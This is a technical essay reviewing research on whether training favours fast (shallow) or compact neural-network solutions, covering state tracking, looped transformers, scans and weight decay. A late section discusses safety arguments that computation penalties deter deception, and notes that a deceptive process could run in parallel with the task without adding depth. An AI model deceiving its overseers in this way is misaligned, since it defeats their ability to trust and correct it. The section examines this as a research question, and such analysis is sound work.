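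In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started small recurrent networks at weights that solve simple language tasks perfectly, such as predicting strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, then trained them further with gradient descent. The networks moved away from the perfect weights and did worse on test data, with or without the usual penalties on large weights. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found that the correct solution for one such language is not an optimum of the usual training objectives.

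Speed cannot explain this drift, because a recurrent network with a fixed architecture performs the same sequence of updates whatever its weights are. Abudy and colleagues attribute the drift to overfitting. Slightly wrong weights can fit a limited set of training strings better than the true rule does. A test on transformers would therefore need to train on fresh sequences throughout, so that the sequential solution and the tree have equally low loss.

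The argument for a speed prior would also need to rule out faults in the gradient. To save memory, Gatmiry and colleagues sent the gradient back through only the last five thoughts. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 51.0% because later training overwrote what the network had learned earlier. Accuracy recovered to 97.4% when they returned to easier problems each time performance on those problems slipped. The network made the same number of passes in every case, so it had lost a working sequential solution without saving any time.

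## The view that step-by-step solutions cost too many weights

The network that learned a sequential solution from Gatmiry and colleagues' curriculum reused the same two layers for each thought, so it had to store its rule only once. An ordinary transformer needs a separate copy of the rule in every layer that uses it, so a simplicity prior that favours compact weights could produce shallow solutions even if training did not favour fast ones.

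### One rule, many copies

The sequential solution to a state-tracking task can use identical layers. In each layer, every position uses attention to fetch the state from the previous position, and the feedforward stage combines that state with the position's own symbol. The first position has the right state after one layer, the second after two, and so on. If the update rule takes P parameters, a sequence of 12 symbols takes 12 layers and 12P parameters. A recurrent network applies one set of weights at every symbol, so it needs only P.

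A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position, so merging six pairs of symbols in parallel takes no more parameters than merging one. The tree covers 12 symbols in four layers. If each layer needs Q parameters to merge two stretches of input, the tree needs 4Q, which is less than the 12P of the step-by-step solution whenever Q is less than 3P.

For parity, the rule for updating the state (even or odd) with a new bit (0 or 1) is a table of four entries, and so is the rule for merging two stretches. If we count table entries as a rough stand-in for parameters, the sequential solution for 12 bits takes 48 entries and the tree takes 16.

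For five shuffled objects, the comparison depends on how many different moves the input can contain. With three possible moves, the update table has 120 × 3 = 360 entries, while a full table for merging two rearrangements has 120 × 120 = 14,400. Over 100 moves, the sequential solution stores 36,000 entries, and a tree with a full table in each of its seven layers stores 100,800. The first few layers could use smaller tables, because only a few orders are possible after two or four moves. With full tables in every layer, the tree stores fewer entries only for inputs longer than 360 moves. But if any of the 120 rearrangements can appear as a move, the update table also has 14,400 entries, and over 100 moves the sequential solution stores 100 tables of that size while the tree stores seven.

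Saving weights therefore does not favour shortcuts on every task. If shortcuts arise because they save weights, they should become more common as researchers allow more kinds of move.

A network also contains all its parameters whether or not it uses them, so extra copies of a rule matter only if training penalises them. One common penalty is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Twelve copies of a rule have 12 times the sum of squared weights of one copy, while the weights of an unused layer can shrink to zero.

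### Facts stored twice

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found signs that training responds to how much storage a solution needs. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on some of the conclusions that follow from two facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They then tested it on conclusions it had not seen.

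The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new conclusions had never exceeded 9.2%. With around 50 times as much training, that accuracy became almost perfect. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

Wang and colleagues traced the final circuit by changing internal values and observing the effect on the answer. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass on "Michelle", and the upper layers look up the second. Because the upper layers cannot use the weights of the lower ones, the network has to store a second copy of the facts. This still takes less storage than memorizing every conclusion. In one setting, the training data contained nine conclusions for each basic fact, so memorizing took ten stored items per fact, while the two-step circuit took at most two. A higher ratio of conclusions to facts made the network generalize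 sooner, as did stronger weight decay.

Memorising takes one lookup and the two-step circuit takes two in sequence, so on this account training moved from a solution with less serial depth to one with more, although both fitted the training data. A bias towards low serial depth would have favoured memorising, so if there was one, the saving in storage outweighed it.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, a 2026 study of a transformer that shares parameters between layers, found that on familiar kinds of data, the network followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. In that network, grokking consisted of fitting memorised facts into an existing structure. If the same holds for ordinary transformers, the change that Wang and colleagues observed was not a switch from one lookup to two.

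The duplicated storage also kept the network from combining some facts. These facts appeared in training but never as part of a conclusion, so nothing in training led the network to copy them into its upper layers. Its accuracy at combining them was still zero after 2 million steps. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share the weights of the first four, the network began to combine them, though it learned this more slowly.

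A second task, deciding which of two people is older, did not need the extra copy. The network looked up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compared them higher up, even for facts it had seen only on their own. Wang and colleagues likened this parallel circuit to the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found. The circuit saves both a serial step and a copy of the facts, so the result does not distinguish a speed prior from a simplicity prior.

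### Looping removes the copies

A looped transformer repeats its layers, so an additional step needs no additional weights. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared such models with ordinary ones of the same depth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tasks:

| Task | Ordinary network | One layer, looped to the same depth | One layer, used once |
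|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 100.0 (12 layers) | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Following 32 links through a string of 256 letters | 99.6 (6 layers) | 99.5 | 49.0 |
| Chains of arithmetic modulo 7 | 73.2 (8 layers) | 73.2 | 24.5 |

These tasks evidently need depth much more than they need different weights in each layer. But the looped networks did not necessarily work step by step. The network that followed 32 links with six runs of a layer covered more than five links per run on average, so it must have learned some form of parallel shortcut.

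Looping also reduces the number of weights the tree needs. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer, looped ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, can combine n rearrangements. Its feedforward stage has a width of |G|² + 6⌈log₂ |G|⌉, where |G| is the number of possible rearrangements, or 14,442 for five objects. A looped network stores either rule only once, so the number of steps no longer affects which rule needs fewer weights. A bias towards compact weights therefore favours the smaller rule, which is the sequential one when there are three possible moves for five objects.

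The researchers also trained language models with about 1 billion parameters and 24 layers. A version with four layers looped six times did worse than the ordinary 24-layer model on questions that a model must answer from memory (6.7% against 11.2%), but better on short exercises such as following a chain of variable assignments (56.9% against 47.5%). They then trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty on differences between successive blocks of four layers, which favored repeating a block over varying it. With the penalty, the model's scores rose to 57.2% on the short exercises and from 29.3% to 36.4% on mathematical word problems, and it predicted text about as well as before. The 24-layer model could have repeated its blocks without the penalty, so ordinary training apparently does not make full use of repetition even where it would help.

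Language models can also reuse layers from one token to the next. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built models that feed the final state at each token into the computation for the next one. They added a "thought token" after each real token, so that the same layers run once more before the model predicts the next word. In models with 16 and 20 layers, this recovered 83% and 95% of the improvement from doubling the number of layers, with about 48% fewer parameters.

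New layers kept a small advantage, which grew from 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error) as the training data increased. Additional repetitions did not always help either. A model trained with up to two thought tokens performed worse with three or four, so it had not learned a general rule that it could keep applying.

### How looped networks use their iterations

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, examined what happens in each iteration. Their networks received the links of a ring of 16 points in shuffled order and had to name the point a given number of hops from a starting point. One network looped a block of four layers eight times. The other had 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs solved the task for every distance from 1 to 15:

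| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Ordinary, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary network failed completely at the highest learning rate but usually succeeded at the middle one, so it had enough weights to store a solution, and training could find one. The extra weights needed for copying may still have made learning harder, but the result fits the learnability view at least as well. Unlike the ordinary network, the looped one also started with its layers' output weights at zero, so weight sharing was not the only difference between them.

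To see how the networks reached their answers, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear readouts to identify the intermediate points from the internal state at the position just before the answer. In the looped network, the points appeared one after another. They then replaced part of this state with the state from a run that had started elsewhere on the same ring. In two of three networks, a swap after the second iteration always made the network finish the other walk, which shows that these networks were using the intermediate points and not just storing them.

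In the successful ordinary network, by contrast, none of the points after the start of a four-hop problem was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all four appeared between layers 26 and 30. The network might have performed the whole walk in those few layers, as we would expect from a bias towards low depth or few copies. But the readouts covered only one position, so the earlier layers could have been merging links at other positions.

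Three of the looped networks applied two layers 16 times to an eight-hop problem. Two of them made about one hop per iteration and finished by iteration 12, leaving the remaining iterations unused. The third reached the answer by iteration 10, but most of the intermediate points never became readable, so it may have used another method. Networks with only four iterations made several hops in each, although their blocks were also four times as deep.

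A result from Sesodia and colleagues counts more directly against a speed prior. On a ring of 16 points, 12 hops forward lead to the same place as four hops back, but their network with 16 iterations still went through all 12 forward hops. A preference for low serial depth would favour the shorter route, but that route needs an additional rule for walking backwards and a way to choose the direction. The network's behaviour is therefore what we would expect from a bias towards compact weights. Training may also have contributed, since it began with one-hop problems and gradually introduced longer ones, which rewards extending the same walk.

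Looped networks seem to behave similarly on state tracking. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained them on counting modulo 60 and on shuffles of four and five objects in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* According to Sesodia and colleagues' summary, the networks completed a fixed number of positions per loop, and the training budget determined that number. A tree would double the number of positions it covers with every loop. If a network adjusts its pace to the budget, it is not finishing as early as it can.

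### Enough steps, one copy, and still wrong

If having to store repeated copies of the rule were the only obstacle to the sequential solution, a looped transformer with one iteration per symbol should learn to track the order of five objects exactly. He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, trained such a network on 10,000 strings of up to 40 moves. It had enough serial steps for the sequential solution and needed to store the rule only once. They counted a string as correct only if the network gave the right order after every move.

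The table shows the percentage of correct strings, averaged over five training runs:

| Network | Five objects, 40 moves | Five objects, 100 moves | Parity, 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 6 layers | 14.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Looped, one iteration per 8 symbols | 14.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Looped, one iteration per symbol | 68.2 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| LSTM | 99.9 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

More iterations clearly helped on 40-move strings, but the looped network did not learn the exact update rule, and it got no 100-move string right. The scoring is strict, since a network that made independent errors on only 1% of moves would get about 67% of 40-move strings completely right, but even that network would not have learned the rule exactly. Overfitting may also have contributed to the errors, because the training set was small (Liu and colleagues had used up to 5 million sequences).

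The parity result is especially hard to explain on the weight-cost view. Parity's update rule has only four entries, the fewest of any task He and Wu tested, compared with 360 for the five objects, but the looped transformer did worst on it. The size of a rule evidently does not determine how hard it is to learn. He and Wu did not examine which algorithm the looped networks used, so the scores do not show whether the networks had partly learned the sequential rule or a shortcut.

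### How a recurrent network learns parity

A recurrent network can start with a large solution and simplify it during training. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a 100-unit network on every string of up to ten bits. At each stage of training, they diagrammed the internal states the network reached and the transitions between them.

At first the network fitted the data by giving each of the 2,047 strings of up to ten bits, including the empty one, its own state. The resulting state diagram did not specify what should follow the longest strings. As the error on the training data reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led back to an existing state, the network had a finite rule. At that moment it became accurate on long strings, including strings of 10,000 bits.

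The merging follows from the way gradient descent changes a smooth function. Suppose two strings should always lead to the same outputs, and the network already gives the right output for one of them. Moving the other string's internal state closer to the first also moves its output closer to the right answer, so reducing the error can pull the two states together. In van Rossem and Saxe's simplified model, two states merge only if they require the same output after every continuation in the training data, and if

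C < N × G^(n−m)

where C is a constant that depends on the network, N is the number of continuations, n the length of the shortest continuation and m the length of the shorter of the two strings. G measures how much the initial weights shrink the distance between two states at each step. Because G is below 1, the right side grows with m, so longer strings merge more readily. Merging also requires enough data and small initial weights. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in the experiment agreed on every future output.

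The model includes no weight decay or other explicit penalty, so gradient descent on its own can favour a more compact rule. But the experiment cannot show whether training favours speed, because a recurrent network has no parallel solution available and merging states does not save it any steps. For the same reason, the success of LSTMs on state tracking is little evidence of which solution a transformer would learn if both were available.

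### A looped network with iterations to spare

In an ordinary transformer, using fewer layers saves both serial steps and copies of the rule. Needing fewer weights can therefore explain shallow circuits, at least on tasks where the merging rule is not much larger than the update rule. It does not explain why Liu and colleagues' networks bypassed the scratchpad, because the sequential solution there needed only one copy of the update rule.

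A simplicity prior, meaning a bias towards compact weights, would discourage long internal searches in an ordinary transformer, because the weights must store the search instructions again for each successive round within a forward pass. A looped transformer reuses the same weights for each round, so the same bias could encourage search.

A looped network can also separate speed from storage. Suppose it has 16 iterations to process 12 rearrangements of five objects, and any of the 120 rearrangements can appear as input. The update table and the merging table are then the same size, and the network stores either one only once. The sequential solution makes one update per iteration and takes 12 iterations, while the tree takes four. Researchers could distinguish them by reading the state after each iteration. The eighth position would first be correct after eight iterations with the sequential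 solution and after three with the tree.

To show a speed prior, the network would have to finish in about four iterations whether it was trained with 16 or 32. If it finished later when it had more iterations, training would be using the available depth instead of saving it. The tree also needs a way to look twice as far back in each iteration as in the one before, so it would not need exactly the same storage as the step-by-step solution.

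A slow result would count against a speed prior only if training can find the tree in this architecture. The researchers could check this by first training the network with four iterations, too few to reach the end of the sequence at one update per iteration. If the network succeeds there but uses 12 iterations when given 16, training could find a faster solution but did not favour it.

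## Whether shortcuts save serial depth or total computation

The number of iterations a looped network needs to reach the right answer measures speed as serial depth. People also use "speed" for several other quantities, and the step-by-step solution is faster by some of them.

### Five measures of cost

- Running time on a sequential machine is the number of steps taken by a computer that does one thing at a time.
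- Circuit size is the number of gates in a circuit, wherever they are.
- Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.
- Arithmetic operations are the additions and multiplications that the hardware performs, including those that make no difference to the answer.
- Elapsed time is what a clock shows. On parallel hardware it depends on the depth, the number of operations and the number of processors that share them.

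Schmidhuber's speed prior is based on running time, while Christiano's question about daemons concerns circuit size. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* uses "the speed prior" for a class of priors, including those based on circuit size, circuit depth, and worst-case or average running time.

He also points out that the members of this class behave differently. Circuit size is partly a measure of simplicity, because the number of gates is a kind of description length. The smallest network that fits the training data tends to do poorly on new data. Penalizing depth seems to do less harm, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well.

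### A hundred inputs

Suppose a network receives 100 inputs and must output the state after each one. Working step by step takes 99 updates after the first state. Each update depends on the one before, so the serial depth is also 99.

The doubling method that Liu and colleagues proved correct is a form of scan, an algorithm that computes the combined effect of every opening stretch of a sequence. In the first layer, 99 positions have a neighbour to combine with. In the second, each position reaches two places back, so 98 have something to fetch, and the numbers continue in the same way:

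99 + 98 + 96 + 92 + 84 + 68 + 36 = 573 compositions

The method has a depth of only 7, but it does almost six times as many combinations as the step-by-step method. Many of these combinations cover overlapping stretches of input.

A work-efficient scan avoids most of the overlap. Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models*, describe a well-known one that sweeps up a tree and then back down. For eight inputs, the upward sweep combines 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then 1–4 and 5–8, and finally 1–8. The downward sweep fills in the missing stretches. It gets 1–3 from 1–2 and 3, for example, and 1–7 from 1–6 and 7. This takes 11 compositions, against 17 for the doubling scan. With 100 inputs, the upward sweep takes 97 compositions and the downward sweep 93, and the longest chain has 11 steps. (In the version that Yau and colleagues describe, both sweeps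 run through the whole tree, which takes 14.)

If only the final state matters, a plain tree is enough, and it reduces the depth without adding any compositions.

| Method | States it produces | Updates or compositions | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | all 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Doubling scan | all 100 | 573 | 7 |
| Work-efficient scan | all 100 | 190 | 11 |
| Tree | the last one | 99 | 7 |

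No scan can avoid the trade-off entirely. Sergeev (2025), in *A note on the depth of optimal fanout-bounded prefix circuits*, gives the general rule for N inputs:

compositions + depth ≥ 2N − 2

For 100 inputs the right side is 198, which the step-by-step method meets exactly. A method of depth 7 therefore needs at least 191 compositions. It probably needs slightly more, since a formula that Sergeev quotes implies that the shallowest method to meet the bound has depth 9 and uses 189. But it doesn't need 573, because a construction in *Optimal Metastability-Containing Sorting via Parallel Prefix Computation* (2019) reaches the minimum depth with fewer than four compositions per input, or fewer than 400 here. The bound covers only methods that merge neighbouring stretches and would work for any merging rule, so it doesn't apply to computing parity by counting.

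Whether the doubling scan saves elapsed time depends on the hardware. If a composition takes as long as an update, 99 processors finish the scan in 7 rounds. Six processors need 98 rounds, and five need at least 115, which is slower than one processor working step by step.

The same trained weights can run at two serial depths. Yau and colleagues study models that process a whole text with a scan during training but update a state one token at a time when generating. Depth grows logarithmically with the text's length in training and linearly in generation. An ordinary LSTM cannot do this, because its update rule cannot merge two stretches of input until the state at the start has been computed.

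### What a composition costs

A composition often takes more computation than an update, although the table counts them as equal. In a gridworld with nine cells, updating a known position takes one lookup. Composing two transition functions takes nine, because the result must specify where an agent would end up from each cell.

A scan can avoid part of this cost. Once a stretch of input reaches back to the start, the actual position is known, and extending it takes a single lookup. In the doubling scan this applies to 99 of the 573 compositions. The other 474 need nine lookups each, which makes

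99 + 9 × 474 = 4,365 lookups

compared with 99 for the step-by-step method. The work-efficient scan needs 918. Even the tree, which looked free in the table, needs 835.

Parity doesn't require this extra work, since combining two bits is as easy as updating one. Composing two shuffles of five objects takes only one lookup if the network stores the full merging table, although that table can be much larger than the update table.

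The count changes again for a transformer, because each layer applies its weights at every position. A transformer that works step by step would apply its update rule at 100 positions in each of 99 layers, or 9,900 times, and only 99 of those results would be new and correct. The doubling scan applies its merging rule 700 times. By this count, the shortcut uses about one-fourteenth as much computation.

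We therefore have to specify whether "total computation" includes wasted operations. A prior towards fewer necessary operations would favour the step-by-step solution on tasks where the network has to give every state, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiments. If only the last state matters, this prior would favour neither solution for parity, but would still favour the step-by-step solution for the gridworld. A prior towards lower serial depth would favour the shortcut in all of these cases. Finding a shortcut cannot support "a speed prior" in general, because it would be evidence for one version and against another.

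### Trading width for depth

At the extreme, a lookup table can replace the calculation. For the parity of 100 bits, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. If gates can take any number of inputs, three levels are enough to read it. With two-input gates, recognising a row takes up to eight levels, and merging the 2⁹⁹ rows that have an odd number of ones takes another 99. This makes the table both deeper and far larger than the step-by-step method.

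This matters for a disagreement in the comments on *Musings on the Speed Prior* about whether strongly penalizing depth would also produce a lookup table. A commenter objected that a table's depth grows with the logarithm of its number of rows, so a task with a shallower circuit would not become a table. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks probably have no circuit that shallow. State tracking does have one, since pairing takes only seven levels here.

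The two-level threshold circuit for parity is a less extreme trade. For 100 bits it has 101 gates, only slightly more than the 99 combinations in the tree, but each first-level gate reads all 100 bits, so the circuit has about 10,000 connections. Computing the parity after every bit this way takes about 5,200 gates, because the count up to each bit needs its own set of gates.

*Sequential Group Composition* compares these costs for neural networks. For addition modulo m, Marchetti and colleagues found that a two-layer network can combine k numbers exactly if its width is at least

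(k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × ⌊m/2⌋

With m = 5, this gives 12 neurons for k = 2 and about 1.1 million for k = 16. The researchers proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, and the two-layer networks they trained followed the formula fairly closely. Some narrower networks still performed well by finding partial solutions.

More depth removes the need for this width. The 12 neurons that add two numbers can serve as a building block. A recurrent network can use the block 15 times in a row to add 16 numbers, or a deep network can arrange 15 copies of it in four layers:

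| Network for adding 16 numbers modulo 5 | Neurons stored | Neuron evaluations | Steps or layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | 1,114,112 | 1,114,112 | 1 hidden layer |
| Recurrent | 12 | 180 | 15 |
| Deep, combining pairs | 180 | 180 | 4 |

The recurrent and deep networks do the same amount of computation, but the recurrent one saves storage and the deep one saves serial depth. A prior on total computation would not favor one over the other, but it would clearly disfavor the two-layer network, which is the shallowest. Marchetti and colleagues constructed the recurrent and deep solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them, though some recurrent networks they trained developed a similar structure.

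### No charge for using a layer

Ordinary training does not directly penalize any of these quantities. The loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and a transformer performs the same operations whether its answer comes from the first layer or the last.

*CWM* (2025), which presents a language model for research on code, derives the number of arithmetic operations in a transformer. Multiplying by N weights takes 2N operations in the forward pass and about twice as many to compute the gradients. Adding the cost of attention gives, for each token in training, approximately

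6N + 6SdL

where S is the length of the input, d the width and L the number of layers. Nothing in the formula depends on the values of the weights. A 16-layer network of width 512 with the usual proportions has about 50 million weights in its layers, so training on sequences of 100 symbols costs about 307 million operations per symbol. The cost is the same for a network that has learned the tree, one that counts, and one that is still guessing. An idle layer saves nothing, because the hardware multiplies by zero as readily as by any other number.

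Researchers can save time by choosing a shallower network, and Liu and colleagues note that this is a major attraction of shallow parallel circuits. But researchers make that choice before training. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* makes a similar point about networks that run several times per answer. Each weight update treats the number of runs as fixed, so the gradient carries no information about whether fewer would have been enough. Brains are different. Hubinger argues that they have a lot of memory but compute slowly in series, so long chains of reasoning take them a long time.

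Any pressure within training must therefore be indirect. Weight decay is an obvious candidate, but it penalises each stored copy of a rule, regardless of how often that copy is used. If the merging and update rules are about the same size, weight decay favours the doubling scan, which stores 7 copies, over the step-by-step solution, which stores 99, even though the scan performs more compositions.

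This also limits what Jacot's theory of small circuits can show about transformers, since a circuit needs new gates each time it applies a rule. The theory's guarantee is too loose to distinguish the doubling scan from the step-by-step method, because the scan's 573 operations are far fewer than the square of the step-by-step method's 99.

In looped networks, weight decay hardly depends on running time at all. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step size δ. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a task. As K grows, the smallest possible total of the weights (each taken to a power p ≥ 1) approaches

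δ^p × K / log₂ K

The networks that minimize the formula's total consist mostly of weights of size δ, so the formula roughly counts nonzero weights. Each such weight's position in the network encodes about log₂ K bits, so the total is smaller than K. A million-bit program needs about 50,000 of these weights, whether it runs for ten steps or a billion.

With a suitable strength of weight decay, the best solution is therefore close to the one a simplicity prior would choose, with no preference for faster computation. However, Musat's theorem describes only this optimum, and gradient descent may not find it.

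Gradient descent could also favour low depth. Galanti and colleagues found that once image classifiers had enough layers, the classes became separable at about the same layer even when more were added. A pressure towards low depth would produce this result. But the researchers trained the networks with weight decay, so the result does not show whether the pressure came from depth itself or from the weights that additional layers need. It also does not suggest a saving in total computation, because the later layers still ran on every image.

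### Arguments that deception costs computation

Several safety arguments rely on total computation. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022) argues that deception takes extra computation, so a preference for programs that use less would discourage it. The post distinguishes limiting the computation available for any one input from penalizing the average amount used. A limit allows deception on easy inputs, where the program has computation to spare, while a penalty on the average does not.

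A transformer's forward pass only limits serial depth. A network with enough layers for its hardest inputs also runs all of them on its easiest inputs, and using the spare layers for something else takes no extra computation. The stronger form of the argument therefore needs a penalty for using available layers, which ordinary training doesn't supply.

Evidence for a bias towards low serial depth would not be enough to show that training discourages deception. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* warns that a penalty on serial computation could miss deceptive processes that run in parallel. If a task takes 40 layers and a deceptive calculation takes 30, a wide enough network can run both at once without adding depth. A depth penalty would discourage the deception only if the deception lengthened the longest chain of serial steps, for example because the model had to finish reasoning about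 its situation before it could start on the task.

Arguments about the smallest circuit have a similar problem. They require evidence that training economizes on gates, but a scan that produces every state uses more compositions than the step-by-step method. If a network had room for both methods, which Liu and colleagues' 16-layer networks did not, learning the scan would be evidence against a preference for small circuits, unless the scan was easier to learn or store.

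## What networks learn when a step-by-step solution fits

Liu and colleagues' 16-layer networks had too few layers to process 100 symbols one at a time. A better test of what training favours would use a task short enough for the network to solve step by step, and trace the algorithm it learns. In the studies closest to this, some networks worked step by step, others merged their inputs in a tree, and others learned rules that fail on part of the data.

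### Four candidate algorithms for shuffled objects

Li and colleagues trained language models on 900,000 sequences of 100 moves, using shuffles of three and of five objects, and scored the predicted order after every move. Their main model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers and had already learned to predict ordinary text. They considered four algorithms that it might learn:

- The sequential algorithm adds one move to the running order in each layer.
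- The parallel algorithm takes the same small number of layers at every length. One exists for three objects, but for five it would exist only if TC⁰ equals NC¹.
- The associative algorithm is a doubling scan.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out, in a few layers, whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. It then uses a scan to choose among the orders that remain.

Each algorithm should produce a different pattern in the network's internal values. One way to look for it is probing, which trains a linear readout on each layer to predict the current order from those values. After l layers, the sequential algorithm would have finished about l of the 100 positions and a scan about 2^l. After six layers, that is about 6 positions for the sequential algorithm and 64 for a scan.

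A readout can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also used patching. They ran the network on one sequence, but in one layer they overwrote its values at the first few positions with values from another sequence that differed only in the first move. If the network then gave the other sequence's answer, the overwritten positions held all the information about the first move that still affected the answer. In a sequential network, this information moves one position to the right per layer, so after five layers the overwritten stretch has to reach about the sixth position to change the answer. In a scan, the necessary stretch roughly doubles with each layer.

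Across sizes and architectures, the models consistently showed one of two signatures, the associative or the parity-associative. Changing only the order of the training data sometimes switched a model from one to the other. The attention patterns also matched these signatures. In the associative networks, the strongest links formed a rough tree that reached further back in later layers. In the parity-associative networks, some early attention heads concentrated on odd moves, as they would need to do to count them. One head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative networks exceeded 6%. Li and colleagues caution that a matching signature is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a given algorithm, and that the real mechanism is probably messier than any of the four algorithms.

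### The shallower solution for three objects

Every rearrangement of three objects is a rotation, with or without a swap. Two counters can therefore track the order of the objects just as they track the car on a circular road, with swaps replacing turns and rotations replacing drives. Liu and colleagues' construction for the car uses four layers for any number of moves, while a scan uses seven layers for 100 moves.

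If training always favoured the least serial depth, the three-object networks should have learned to use both counters, but none did. The parity-first networks computed the first counter, then worked out the rest with a scan. This is evidence against a strict preference for the fewest layers, but less so against a weak one, because the second counter has to distinguish up to 201 running totals and may be harder to learn than a scan.

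The networks that computed parity first were not better at the task. They learned to get the parity right over the whole sequence before they learned to predict the order, and they generally coped less well with longer sequences. Li and colleagues could induce this algorithm by training a network on parity beforehand. Training first on artificial documents, in which certain moves tended to occur together, led to the associative algorithm instead. Which algorithm a network used therefore depended on what it had learned earlier, although the numbers of layers the two need differ by at most a few.

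### Twelve layers and a hundred moves

The study is weaker evidence about the sequential solution, because a 12-layer network that makes one update per layer can reach only the 13th of the 100 orders. Li and colleagues also trained larger GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that size had little effect on which algorithm they learned. But the largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers and the largest Pythia 36, so none had enough layers for 99 updates. So their finding that the models did not work step by step "even when" they could in theory applies only to short stretches at the start of a sequence. Even there, the network may have reused the circuit it needed for later positions.

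An additional experiment by Li and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They trained five GPT-2 models on only the first 10 moves of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally 100. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the sequential solution fitted during the first stage. After the second stage, all five models were perfect on 25 moves, and by the end two had learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-first one. But the researchers classified the models by their accuracy at different lengths, which cannot distinguish a sequential solution from a scan at 10 moves. A network could therefore have started with the sequential solution and switched when the sequences became too long for its number of layers.

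### Arithmetic with the steps in order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, gave a network more than twice as many layers as steps. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of one to five additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as

a = 7 + 4, b = 9 − a, c = b + 5

The network had to give the value of c immediately, without writing out a or b. Here a is 11, b is −2 (which is 21 modulo 23) and c is 3.

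Pairing also works on this chain, even though it looks inherently sequential. Every step adds a number to the previous value, subtracts a number from it, or subtracts it from a number. Any two consecutive steps combine into a single step of one of these three types. For example, "subtract from 9, then add 5" is the same as "subtract from 14". A five-step chain therefore takes either five updates in sequence or three levels of pairing, and 12 layers are enough for either.

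When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network solved every test problem with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and almost 90% of seven-step problems, although it had met neither length in training. Three tests suggest that it worked step by step:

- The researchers changed the first number and traced the effect with patching. The effect moved diagonally through the network, reaching the end of each later step in a deeper layer.
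- They changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the second result the same, as in replacing a = 7 + 4, b = 9 − a with a = 7 + 1, b = 6 − a. Patching then had little effect from the third step on, so the later steps depended on the result and not on how the network had reached it.
- They limited how far back attention could reach. Each step takes six tokens. With a window of six, the network lost its ability entirely, but its accuracy recovered quickly once the window included the previous step.

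The third test best distinguishes the two solutions. In a doubling scan, the second layer has to reach two steps back and the third layer four. A window covering little more than one step should therefore disable the scan but not a step-by-step network, which needs only the previous result.

This outcome counts against a speed prior that favours low serial depth, because such a prior would make the three-level tree more likely than the five updates. The evidence is only moderate, since the tree would save just two layers and the network also trained on shorter chains. Each additional update it learned would let it solve problems one step longer, up to five steps, much as in a curriculum. Training may therefore have produced the sequential solution because it was easy to learn, despite some preference for speed.

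Neither solution clearly needs less storage. There are 46 different steps modulo 23, so a table for updating a value has 23 × 46 = 1,058 entries and a table for merging two steps has 46 × 46 = 2,116. Five copies of the update table have 5,290 entries, while the tree has between 4,232 and 6,348, depending on whether its upper levels can use the smaller table.

### Arithmetic with the steps shuffled

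Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on problems whose steps appeared in varying orders. It still solved every two-step problem, but only about 40% of those with five steps. On five-step problems whose steps appeared in calculation order, accuracy was 92% when no step subtracted a variable from a number, 20% when one step did, and 4% when two did, which is about the accuracy of guessing.

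The network appears to have added up the numbers in the problem, each with the sign in front of it. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = b + 4, this method gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. The method fails for b = 3 − a, because subtracting a variable reverses the sign of everything that went into it. Each step after the first had a one-in-four chance of containing such a subtraction, so about 32% of five-step problems contained none. A network that solved only those problems, plus an occasional one of the others, would score about as low as this one did.

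Summing signed numbers takes very little serial depth, but it is a statistical shortcut that gave wrong answers to the kind of problem the network trained on. It is therefore not an example of training favoring a shortcut over an equally accurate sequential solution. Too little depth doesn't seem to explain the errors, since going from 12 to 24 layers did not improve accuracy.

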